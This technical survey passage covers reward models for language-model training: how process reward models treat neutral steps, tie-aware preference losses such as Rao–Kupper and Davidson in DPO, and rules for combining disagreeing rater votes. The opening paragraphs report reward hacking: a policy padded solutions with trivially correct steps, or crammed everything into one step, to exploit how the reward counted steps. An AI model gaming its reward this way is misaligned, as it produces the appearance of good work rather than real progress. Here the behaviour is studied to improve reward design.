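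A small change in how the reward counts steps can make a policy switch from padding its solutions to putting everything in one step. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 60% of the reward on the reward model's judgment of the whole solution and 40% on the share of steps that it marked correct. If nine of ten steps are correct, that share is 90%, and adding ten trivially correct steps raises it to 95%. The policy learned to split simple operations into ever smaller steps. A problem that took 19 steps early in training took 39 later, and this reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four they tried. When another reward divided each step's points by the number of steps, the policy put whole solutions into a single step.

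*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise reports both excess steps and extremely short solutions. Developers have started to guard against padding in advance. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward that subtracts 0.3 points when the reward model flags reasoning that goes in circles and the policy doesn't reach the right answer. The stated reason is that policies often repeat early steps that earn partial credit.

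Even a crude reward doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that earned a bonus for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, it wrote 6.1 lines on average. Correct answers had more lines than incorrect ones (6.5 against 5.5), and a larger share of those lines contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). This pattern would be unlikely if the policy had simply been adding empty lines to collect the bonus. But lines beyond the third earned no extra bonus, so the result doesn't show that a reward for every step would be safe.

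These experiments show that padding is a risk when the reward sums step scores or depends on the share of correct steps, but they don't show how much of that risk comes from the treatment of neutral steps. To find out, researchers would have to train two reward models on the same PRM800K labels, one counting neutral as positive and the other as negative, and then train a policy on each with everything else unchanged.

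### How later projects label steps

Most later projects have dropped the neutral class. Lightman and colleagues also dropped it in their smaller experiments, where the large reward model labeled data for smaller ones. They counted a step as incorrect if the large model gave the negative class a probability above 20%, and as correct otherwise. A step that was almost certainly neutral therefore counted as correct.

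Qwen, Alibaba's family of AI models, includes a reward model trained on PRM800K that other researchers often use for comparison. Its developers treated neutral labels as positive. This follows the labeling instructions, under which neutral steps are correct, but it leaves the reward model unable to mark a step as both correct and useless.

In *PSPO*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) kept three values when collecting their own labels on numerical reasoning problems. A correct step that doesn't help reach the conclusion gets a 0, while an irrelevant step gets a −1, the same as an error. Only about a tenth of the labels were neutral, so the researchers duplicated neutral and negative steps until neutral ones made up a quarter of the training data.

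To train the policy, however, Li and colleagues used only the probability of the positive class as a step's score. A step rated 0.30 positive, 0.68 neutral and 0.02 negative scores 0.30, just as it would if neutral counted as negative. The neutral class helps the reward model learn to distinguish useless steps from wrong ones, but the score used to train the policy doesn't reflect that distinction.

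They handled solution length separately. Multiplying the step scores favors short solutions, and in their experiments the average reward fell once a solution had more than three steps. They took the t-th root of the product, where t is the number of steps, so that four steps at 0.90 score 0.90 instead of 0.656. They then multiplied the result by a curve that depends only on t. With their settings, the curve peaks at about 1.0 for four steps and falls to 0.74 for eight and 0.39 for twelve. The average solution grew from 2.6 to 3.1 steps. The curve discourages padding regardless of the labels, but it also penalizes solutions to hard problems that need twelve steps.

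Many newer reward models use only the labels "correct" and "incorrect", and only up to the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues explain that labeling stops there because, once a solution contains a mistake, it is unclear what it means for a later step to be correct. A step may follow perfectly from a false premise. The label for a solution is therefore the position of its first error, and every earlier step counts as correct, including those that make no progress.

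Rahman and colleagues had a language model label each step, with instructions to give no partial credit and to mark a step incorrect if it had any errors or omissions. The model checked each solution 16 times, and the majority decided each step's label. This worked well for finding errors, as the majority labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, against 76% for a single check. But a step that passes nine of the 16 checks gets the same label as one that passes all of them. The majority label therefore discards the vote counts, which give a measure of ambiguity, and ambiguity is what "neutral" meant in the main text on PRM800K.

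ProcessBench, the usual test for these models, has no neutral label either. It contains 3,400 solutions, and the reward model has to find the first error in each or report that there is none. A model can get a perfect score without distinguishing useful steps from ones that add nothing, so a high score is no evidence that it will avoid rewarding padding.

### Correctness and progress

The three labels in the PRM800K instructions combine judgments of whether a step is correct and whether it helps solve the problem. Two-class labels record only correctness. This is probably enough for best-of-N sampling, where the aim is to find an error-free solution among those already generated. A developer training a policy also needs to know whether steps help, because a policy can keep producing correct steps without reaching a solution.

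Human labelers can find it hard to judge whether a step makes progress. The PRM800K labelers knew the final answer but had no worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them toward one method. An odd substitution may look useless until three steps later. A labeler might well mark a checking step as neutral because it brings the solution no closer to an answer, but Cheng and colleagues point out that checking and backtracking improve reasoning. A developer who penalises every neutral step could end up with a policy that never checks its work.

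Developers can also measure progress automatically. In Monte Carlo estimation, a language model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the developer counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

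The change in the soft label from one step to the next can identify an idle step, though neither the soft nor the hard label can do so alone. Suppose six of eight continuations succeed from the line 5x = 6x − 14, and six of eight also succeed after the solution swaps the two sides of the equation. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1 both times, so the new line looks good on either label. The change is zero, which correctly shows that the line added nothing. If all eight continuations succeed after the next line, the change is 0.25. A misleading remark might reduce the number of successes from six to three, a change of −0.375. The change therefore separates the two kinds of step that PRM800K calls neutral, because it is near zero for idle steps and negative for misleading ones.

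Such measurements are noisy and take a lot of computation. If the true chance of success is 75%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of 0.15. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.22, so a gain of 0.25 is barely distinguishable from no gain. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 150 continuations per step.

The result also depends on which model continues the solution. Xie and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model takes the next one. A wrong step may get a good label because a strong model corrects the mistake, and a correct step may get a bad label because a weak model fails afterward. In their comparison, hard labels agreed with the human labels in PRM800K on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the model. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%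 when another language model found and excluded continuations that had corrected an earlier mistake.

This is a strong objection to using Monte Carlo estimates as labels of correctness. It is weaker against using them to measure progress, which depends on the solver: a hint that lets a weak model solve a problem may add nothing for a strong one. In training, the relevant solver is the policy itself, so the estimates would have to come from the current policy and be repeated as it improves, because a step that helps early in training may make no difference by the end.

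## Training on pairs that raters call equal

Developers can discard a tie or train on it in one of several ways. The choice affects reward models and DPO, because both learn from reward margins.

### The main treatments

Many developers drop ties, as the Llama 3 team did with near-equal pairs. Others avoid producing them. The developers of Qwen2 sampled several responses to each prompt and paired the ones their reward model scored highest and lowest, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. A model trained without ties still has to score near-equal answers.

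When a rater calls two answers equal, a developer can force a winner by making the rater choose or by picking an answer at random. The developer can then use the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Another option is a half label, which gives each answer a target of one half, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips.

Statisticians had another solution long before RLHF, which was to treat a tie as a third outcome with its own probability. In 1967, Rao and Kupper proposed a model of a rater with limited perception. The rater perceives the true margin d plus some random noise, and names a winner only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold α. If the noise has the same distribution as in the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities are

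P(A wins) = σ(d − α)

P(B wins) = σ(−d − α)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) σ(d − α) σ(−d − α), where ν = e^α.

The last line is 1 minus the other two. When α = 0, ν is 1, so ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson's model, from 1970, has no threshold. Davidson wanted the odds of A beating B to stay at e^d, as in the Bradley–Terry model, however many ties there are. He also made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two probabilities of winning (the square root of their product). This gives

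P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)).

In both models, ν controls how often raters call equally good answers a tie. That share is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) for Rao–Kupper and ν/(ν + 1) for Davidson, so raters call half of all equal pairs ties when ν = 3 in Rao–Kupper or ν = 1 in Davidson. With these values, the models diverge as the margin d grows. At d = 2, Rao–Kupper gives A a 71% chance of winning, B 4% and a tie 25%, while Davidson gives 53%, 7% and 39%.

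If raters also say how strongly they prefer an answer, the developer can use the grade to set either the required gap between the rewards or a soft label between one half and one, such as 0.75 for "slightly better". Meta's required gap m for Llama 2, described earlier, is closely related to Rao–Kupper, whose loss on a clear win, −log σ(d − α), is Meta's loss with m = α. A required gap and a soft label can move the rewards for the same pair in opposite directions. Suppose the preferred answer's reward is already higher by 2. A required gap of 1 still pushes the rewards further apart, because its loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but a soft label of 0.75 pulls them back together, because its loss is lowest at a margin of 1.10.

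### How hard each treatment pulls

Suppose a rater calls two answers equal, but the model currently gives them a margin of d = 2. Training reduces the margin if the slope of the loss with respect to d is positive, and increases it if the slope is negative.

The loss for a forced win by A is −log σ(d), which has a slope of −σ(−d). For a forced win by B it is −log σ(−d), with a slope of σ(d). The half label averages the two:

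slope = ½σ(d) − ½σ(−d) = σ(d) − ½ = 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38.

For Rao–Kupper, the loss on a tie is −log P(tie). The logarithm turns the product in the formula into a sum, so the slope is

σ(d + α) − σ(α − d) = 0.96 − 0.29 = 0.67.

For Davidson, the slope is

½ − (e^(−d) + ν e^(−d/2)) / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2)) = 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23.

| Treatment | Slope at d = 2 | Effect on the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
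| Drop the pair | 0 | None |
| Force a win for the higher answer | −0.12 | Pushes them apart |
| Force a win for the lower answer | 0.88 | Pulls them together |
| Half label | 0.38 | Pulls them together |
| Rao–Kupper, ν = 3 | 0.67 | Pulls them together |
| Davidson, ν = 1 | 0.23 | Pulls them together |

If the developer picks the winner at random, the average slope is (0.88 − 0.12)/2, or 0.38, the same as for the half label. A half label therefore has the same average effect on training as a random pick, but without the noise. This equivalence fails when a rater breaks ties by length or formatting, because those choices consistently favor the same kind of response and don't cancel out.

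The slopes for the three tie-aware treatments are not directly comparable, because the slope for a clear win also differs between them. At a margin of 2, a clear win for A has a slope of −0.12 under Bradley–Terry, −0.29 under Rao–Kupper and −0.27 under Davidson. At that margin, one tie offsets about three clear wins with half labels, about two with Rao–Kupper and slightly less than one with Davidson.

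The slope on a tie also depends on ν. If raters mark only a fifth of equal pairs as ties, ν is 1.5 in the Rao–Kupper model, and the slope rises from 0.67 to 0.75. A tie is stronger evidence that the answers are close when raters rarely use the tie button.

Davidson's model with ν = 1 turns out to be the half label in another form. Its denominator is then the square of 1 + e^(−d/2), so

P(A wins) = σ(d/2)² and P(tie) = 2 σ(d/2) σ(−d/2).

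These are the probabilities for a rater who makes two independent Bradley–Terry comparisons at half the margin and calls a tie when the two results differ. For both wins and ties, the loss is twice the half-label loss at a margin of d/2, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Switching from half labels to Davidson with ν = 1 therefore changes only the scale of the rewards.

### Adding ties to DPO

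Chen and colleagues tested what happens when DPO's training data includes ties. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate from Chinese and French into English, and a smaller one to summarise Reddit posts. Each task had a set of clear pairs and a set of tied pairs. They ran ordinary DPO on the clear pairs alone and, separately, on both sets together, treating the slightly higher-scoring output in each tied pair as the winner. They also ran two variants of DPO on both sets, one using Rao–Kupper with ν = 3 and the other using Davidson with ν = 1.

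Automatic scores, rather than human raters, determined which of these pairs counted as ties. For translation, the researchers sampled 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two versions with the closest scores as a tie. For summaries, they first trained a model with DPO on the full set of human preferences. For each prompt, they then counted the pair with the smallest reward margin as a tie, even though a human had picked a winner. About 15% of the summary pairs were ties, compared with half of the translation pairs.

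The summarization results below show how often each policy's summary beat one written by a person on 256 posts, as judged by a separate reward model. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting model, where 0 means no change. Each method ran at several values of β, the DPO setting that controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to its starting model.

| Training | Best win rate (KL) | Win rate at a modest KL (KL) |
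|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 71.5% (57) | 63.7% (10) |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 69.5% (71) | 57.4% (17) |
| Rao–Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 68.0% (12) | 68.0% (12) |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 71.5% (54) | 67.6% (13) |

Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO training lowered the win rate and, at the same β, usually kept the policy closer to the starting model. The tie-aware variants largely avoided the drop in win rate, and their advantage was clearest when the policy had not moved far from the starting model. Each win rate is based on only 256 posts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, and every run used the same random seed. The pattern across settings is therefore better evidence than any single difference in win rate.

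Chinese translation gave a similar picture. The starting model had a BLEURT score of 61.6. DPO on clear pairs raised it to 67.1 at a KL of 29, while adding ties limited it to 66.6. Rao–Kupper also reached 67.1, but at a KL of only 12, and Davidson did so at 15. (DPO on clear pairs once scored 67.7, by writing translations three times as long as the references.)

The French results are less favourable to the tie-aware variants. All four methods had best scores between 76.4 and 76.6, but at one setting the Rao–Kupper translations were 57% longer than the references. Their score on BLEU, which counts matching phrases, was 24.4, against 38.8 for ordinary DPO on clear pairs at the same β. The BLEURT scores barely reflected this problem. Because BLEURT was also used to choose the training pairs, its scores are weak evidence of whether the translations improved.

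There is a simple reason why ties keep a policy near its start. In DPO, the ideal policy satisfies

π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β),

where π₀ is the starting model and p is the true probability that raters prefer A. For a tie, p is one half and the last factor is 1, so the policy should keep the starting model's ratio between the two outputs. The more ties in the data, the more of these ratios training tries to preserve.

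In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues measured reward margins on new pairs of Chinese translations. After DPO on clear pairs alone, with ties dropped and β = 0.1, the margins on tied pairs averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. A margin of 13 corresponds to near certainty, so the model often had an extreme preference between translations that BLEURT scored almost the same. Adding ties with forced winners reduced the standard deviation to 4.8. The Davidson model reduced it to 2.0 and the Rao–Kupper model to 1.3.

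To check that the summary ties were real, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in every tied pair. Ordinary DPO had a win rate of 58.6% with the original labels and 60.9% with the swapped ones, so the choice of winner seems to have carried little useful information. At the same β, Rao–Kupper reached 68.0% and Davidson 68.8%.

Liu, Ge and Zhu used language models to find ties in a public dialogue dataset of over 160,000 pairs. Llama 3 70B labeled 847 pairs as equally good and Qwen2 72B labeled 3,553, at most about 2% of the dataset. People who have a tie button use it far more often. They then trained a small model on various mixtures of tied and clear pairs, using either ordinary DPO or a Rao–Kupper version. The Rao–Kupper version won more often as the share of ties rose, and won clearly when all the pairs were ties.

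They take this as evidence that ties improve the reward model, but the result from training only on ties has a simpler explanation. DPO normally begins with the policy equal to the starting model, so every margin is 0. The loss on a tie has zero slope there, so training on ties alone should leave the policy unchanged. The comparison is then between an unchanged model and one that DPO trained on the dataset's forced winners. It suggests that training on those winners did harm, rather than that training on ties helped.

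### Labels as shares of a population

Half labels extend easily to finer scales. Liu, Pan and colleagues, whose objection to merging grades came up earlier, turn each grade into a number z between 0 and 1 and use the loss

−z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

The label z is 1 for a clear win for A, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a clear win for B. The only assumption about raters is that the labels are unbiased, meaning that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, 60% of raters could give a label of 1 and the other 40% a label of 0.5, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

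Under this assumption, the number of grades doesn't change what the model learns from unlimited data. The loss is linear in z, so only the average label matters. Finer grades help with limited data because the labels vary less. In the 80% example, a forced choice gives labels of 0 or 1 with a variance of 0.16. The three-grade labels above have a variance of 0.06, and if raters could all answer "0.8", the variance would be zero. The researchers prove more generally that finer grades lower a standard bound on how badly a model can overfit.

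To make the assumption hold in practice, they propose telling raters what each grade means. For example, the guidelines would define "slightly better" to mean that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This gives developers a number to train on, but raters would have to estimate what other people prefer instead of reporting their own preference.

The researchers defend the idea with a 1907 report on a competition to guess an ox's weight, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The example is encouraging, but the guessers could all see the ox, while a rater can't see the population. If most raters assume that others share their taste, their errors won't cancel.

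Suppose 60% of raters pick A when they have to choose. If the assumption holds, A's share plus half the ties should still be 60% after the developer adds a tie button. A split of 40% for A, 40% ties and 20% for B fits the assumption. But if A's supporters have weaker preferences than B's and switch to "tie" more often, the split might be 30%, 40% and 30%. The average label is then 0.5, which hides the raters' preference for A. A developer could test the assumption by showing the same pairs to two groups of raters, one with the button and one without.

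### Results by number of grades and share of ties

Liu, Pan and colleagues tested their method on a public collection of 77,000 pairs, but without human grades. A 27-billion-parameter reward model, itself trained on these pairs, supplied a preference probability for each one. The researchers softened the probabilities so that most pairs had only a mild preference, then drew labels from them with two, three or five grades. They trained two small reward models on each kind of label, and on the exact probabilities, with five runs apiece. Accuracy on RewardBench, a test made of other data, was:

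| Labels | Llama 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two grades | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding the middle grade produced most of the gain, more than three points for both models. Going from three grades to five added 0.8 points for Llama and nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the same collection, all the differences were under one point.

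The experiment probably exaggerates the value of a tie option, because its three-grade labels never favored the less preferred answer, while real raters who have a tie button sometimes do. In the three-grade condition, a pair with a 70% preference for A could get the label "A wins" or "tie", but never "B wins". In the two-grade condition, the same pair had a 30% chance of "B wins". About half of the three-grade labels were ties, which implies that about a quarter of the two-grade labels were wins for the less preferred answer.

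A further experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties:

| Share of ties | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 92.2% | 93.6% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 34.3% | 48.1% |

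Both models failed when trained only on ties. Their loss was 0.693, the value for a model that predicts 50% on every pair. A model can fit every tie by giving all answers the same reward, so it can't learn from ties alone which answers are better.

As the share of ties in the training pairs varied from 0% to 75%, ties improved accuracy slightly on held-out pairs and had no consistent effect on RewardBench. They affected the models' confidence much more. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the average loss against the 27B model's probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Unlike clear wins, ties give a model examples where a wide margin between the two responses is wrong.

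A developer can't tell from the table whether to drop ties. With 75% ties, only 8,192 pairs had a winner, yet accuracy was close to that of a model trained on 32,768 clear pairs. Perhaps ties are nearly as useful as clear pairs, or perhaps 8,192 clear pairs were enough. The researchers would have had to train a model on those 8,192 pairs without the ties to distinguish between these explanations.

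Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, did compare dropping ties with half labels, though not for language models. They trained models to predict the next state of simple puzzles from judgments about which of two predicted moves was more realistic. A program gave the judgments by measuring each prediction's error, and it declared a tie when the errors were identical. The researchers chose the questions either at random or where the model was most uncertain. After 10,000 labels, the prediction errors were:

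| Puzzle | Questions | Ties dropped | Half labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Random | 0.023 | 0.021 |
| Maze | Uncertain | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Sliding tiles | Random | 1.26 | 1.27 |
| Sliding tiles | Uncertain | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Sokoban | Random | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Sokoban | Uncertain | 0.078 | 0.085 |

There is no consistent winner, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. The conditions should favor half labels because every tie was exact, but some ties were probably between identical predictions. A model always gives identical predictions the same score, so it learns nothing from half labels on those pairs. Bhamidipaty and colleagues kept dropping ties as their default.

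### Whether a separate tie model is worth it

Liu, Pan and colleagues argue against using the Rao–Kupper formula to train reward models. It adds a parameter that developers have to tune, and a scale with five grades would need two more. They also see no use for the tie probabilities it produces, because a reward model only has to score better answers higher.

The objection about tuning ν is weaker than it looks. Chen and colleagues never tuned it. They assumed that raters would call half of all equal pairs ties, and the resulting models worked well. A developer who has ties from human raters could also estimate ν from the data. Ordinal labels require a similar choice, since someone has to decide what number "slightly better" stands for. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest 75% in their guidelines but use 80% in their experiments. Their objection is stronger for scales with many grades, where a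 formula with several thresholds is harder to fit and explain than a list of soft labels.

Whether a reward model needs the tie formula depends on what its margins are supposed to mean. If raters behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, half labels shrink the margins, just as random winners do. With a true margin of 2 and ν = 3, A wins 71% of the time and ties 25% of the time, so the average label is 0.71 + 0.12 = 0.83. That label corresponds to a Bradley–Terry margin of 1.61 rather than 2.

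Liu, Ge and Zhu want to recover the margin behind the rater's judgment, so they count the missing 0.39 as an error. Liu, Pan and colleagues define the target as the share of people who prefer A, so they treat 0.83 as the correct target for the same fitted model.

The shrinkage never changes which answer has the higher reward, so with enough data it makes no difference to best-of-N sampling. In reinforcement learning, smaller margins weaken the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers can largely compensate by lowering the penalty, but not completely, because the shrinkage is uneven. With ν = 3, small margins shrink by about a quarter, while a margin of 5 shrinks by only a tenth.

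In a simulation with known true rewards, Liu, Ge and Zhu found that a Rao–Kupper reward model estimated margins more accurately than a Bradley–Terry model trained with random winners assigned to ties. The average improvement was only 0.02 to 0.04, even though they had generated the data with the Rao–Kupper formula. They also developed a correction for datasets without tie labels, which uses the current margin to estimate the shrinkage and subtracts it during training. The correction raised a very small model's accuracy on test pairs from 53% to as much as 60%. This gain probably reflects how the model learned in a single pass through the data, because a correction that only rescales margins shouldn't change which answer wins once training is complete.

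The DPO experiments by Chen and colleagues contain the best available comparison of half labels with Rao–Kupper, although the paper doesn't present it as one. Davidson with ν = 1 is the half label on another scale, so their Davidson policy at β = 0.4 is in effect a half-label policy at β = 0.2. It tied with Rao–Kupper on Chinese translation, at 67.1, and had the higher best win rate on summaries, at 71.5% against 68.0%. Rao–Kupper reached its best results with less movement from the starting model, but these experiments give no evidence that it produces better outputs. For a developer who has only wins and ties, half labels are simpler and appear to lose little.

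All of this evidence comes from ties that programs made or inferred. Ties declared by people, such as WebGPT's raters and visitors to arena sites, may behave differently, because some come from people who couldn't judge the answers.

### Good ties, bad ties and mixed ties

Some ties may be more useful than others. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for generated videos. Raters marked each video as a pass or a fail on criteria such as physical plausibility, rather than comparing videos. The researchers then used these labels to pair videos, often from different prompts. They treated a pass as better than a fail and two passes as a tie with a label of one half, but never paired two fails.

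Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 78.3%. The ties had a larger effect when the researchers used the reward model to train a video generator. The generator's score for realistic people on VBench2, an automatic test, rose from 0.843 before training to 0.869 without ties and 0.900 with them. Its score for motion quality rose from −0.10 to 0.17 without ties and 0.33 with them.

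Their explanation is that a reward model trained only on passes against fails has no reason to score all passes alike. It might give a few of them very high rewards for some superficial feature, which the generator then learns to produce. The training method they used makes this worse. It generates a group of videos for each prompt and turns each reward r into an advantage,

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

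which determines how strongly training encourages that video. Suppose two bad videos have rewards of 0 and two good ones have 3 and 9. The advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63, so training ignores one of the good videos entirely. If ties bring the good rewards to 5.5 and 6.5, the advantages become −0.99, −0.99, 0.83 and 1.16, and training encourages both.

Lian and colleagues argue that it would be a mistake to treat two failed videos as a tie, since one might be slightly deformed and the other grotesque. This is reasonable, but two videos that pass can also differ in quality. The objection applies to inferring a tie from two separate labels, not to cases where a rater has watched both videos and called them equally bad.

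There is still a case for treating good outputs as equal but not bad ones. As a policy improves, more of its outputs fall in the range that raters consider good, so false differences there have more influence on later training. Among bad outputs, a reward model that can tell "slightly wrong" from "hopeless" helps a weak policy improve, and treating all fails as equal would remove that signal. The drawback of treating all passes as equal is that the policy gets less reward for going from good to excellent.

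A tie can also hide a trade-off. In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had experts score edited images from 1 to 4 for how well they followed the instruction and for visual quality. Image A might follow the instruction better while image B looks better, so they tie overall. The researchers included such a pair in the training data twice, once with A as the winner and once with B. They report a smoother training loss and more consistent gains on validation data.

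With a Bradley–Terry loss, this amounts to a half label with double weight. The two copies have a combined loss of

−log σ(d) − log σ(−d),

which is twice the half-label loss. It is also lowest at d = 0, and at a margin of 2 its slope is 0.76 instead of 0.38. Opposite labels can't make such a model understand the trade-off any better than a half label would.

The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained predicts an uncertainty along with each score, so opposite labels can make it less certain about the two images without moving their average scores together. That may be a sensible response to a trade-off. But their ranking loss first combines the scores for instruction following and visual quality into one number, so the model can't learn from either copy of the pair which image won on which criterion. A separate loss for each criterion would keep that information, with A as the winner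 for following the instruction and B for visual quality.

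## Combining labels when raters disagree

When several people judge the same pair of outputs, the developer needs a rule for turning their answers into training labels. If they disagree, the rule can determine whether the reward model learns a clear win, a near tie or nothing from the pair.

### One pair under different rules

Suppose four raters compare outputs A and B. Two prefer A, one prefers B, and one calls a tie. No answer has more than half the votes, so a strict majority vote gives no label. Under plurality, the most common answer wins, so the pair gets the hard label "A wins", for which no finite margin is best.

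Two raters prefer A, one prefers B and one calls a tie. If the developer keeps every vote and counts the tie as one half, A's share is (1 + 1 + 0 + ½)/4 = 0.625, and the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.625/0.375) = 0.51. If the developer drops the tie, A has two votes out of three and the best margin rises to 0.69. Dropping a judgment of no difference therefore trains the reward model to favor A more strongly.

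Averaging the four answers into one soft label also gives 0.625. The best margin is the same as with four separate labels, but four labels produce a gradient four times as large as one, so keeping every label gives more weight to pairs with more raters. Some developers round the average to the nearest answer on the form, which makes this pair a tie because 0.625 is closer to ½ than to 1.

| Rule | Target for A | Best margin |
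|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 1 | No finite value |
| Every vote, tie as one half | 0.625 | 0.51 |
| Every vote except the tie | 0.667 | 0.69 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unanimous pairs only | Pair discarded | None |

A developer can also use one rater's answer, chosen at random. Over many pairs this gives the same average target as keeping every vote, but with much more noise.

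With only four votes, the standard error of the 0.625 is about 0.24, so the gap between 0.625 and 0.667 hardly matters for this pair alone. It matters more across a dataset, because dropping ties always moves a target away from one half, unless it was already there. A unanimity rule has a similar bias because it keeps only pairs on which all raters agreed, so the reward model gets no examples of pairs that divide people.

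### Weighting raters by reliability

These rules treat all raters alike. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a procedure that weights raters by their apparent reliability. It works without an answer key, provided the raters have judged many of the same items.

1. For each item, start with the vote shares as the probabilities that each answer is the true one.
2. Using those probabilities, estimate how often each rater gives each answer when the truth is A, when it is B, and so on. Also estimate how common each true answer is.
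3. Using the estimates from step 2, recalculate the probability of each true answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(truth is t) ∝ p(t) × P(rater 1's answer | t) × P(rater 2's answer | t) × …

Here p(t) is how common the true answer t is, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose A and B are equally common as true answers, and the procedure has estimated that rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time. Rater 1 votes for A and the other two vote for B. The product is ½ × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072 for A and ½ × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for B. A is therefore the true answer with a probability of 0.80, although a majority vote would have chosen B.

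The procedure assumes that every item has one true answer, that a rater is equally reliable on easy and hard items, and that raters make their mistakes independently.

The assumption of a true answer matters most on contested pairs. Suppose the votes are again A, A, B and tie, and that "tie" can be the true answer. If all three answers are equally common, and each rater is right 70% of the time and otherwise equally likely to give either wrong answer, the probability that A is the true answer is 0.70. With forty raters voting in the same proportions, that probability rises above 99.9%, while A's share of the vote, counting a tie as half a vote, stays at 0.625. This growing certainty makes sense if the votes are imperfect readings of one fact, but not if they record what different people like, because half the raters still don't prefer A.

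The procedure can also rate people as inaccurate because their taste differs from the majority's. Suppose seven of ten raters share one taste and the other three have the opposite taste, so the two groups disagree on every pair. After the first pass, the three appear to be right 30% of the time, and after a few more passes, almost never. Since a rater who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, the procedure then counts their votes for B as evidence for A. Real groups agree on many pairs, which makes the effect milder, but a consistent minority can still lose weight because it is outnumbered.

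### What happened when models trained on each rule

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared five rules using the same human ratings. The researchers used a model without safety filters to generate responses to gender-related prompts, so that participants would see some objectionable ones. Each of the 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, read five responses and rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each was toxic, helpful, emotionally aware, sensitive and stereotypically biased. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses.

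About three people rated each response, and 85% of the time they didn't all give the same rating. This figure includes cases where raters differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree", so it doesn't show how often they took opposite sides.

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models and the approximate number of labels each rule leaves. Ali and colleagues don't report the sizes of their training sets, so the label counts are estimates based on the number of ratings and how often raters agreed.

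| Rule | Labels left | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest rating | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | 240–275 | −0.039 |

Requiring unanimity left about a twentieth of the labels, which could explain most of its poor result. A fair test would have compared it with a similar number of ratings chosen at random. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging beat the most common rating, because both rules give one label per response, though the number of DPO pairs could still differ because two responses with the same label have no winner. Keeping every rating tripled the number of labels but did only slightly better than averaging.

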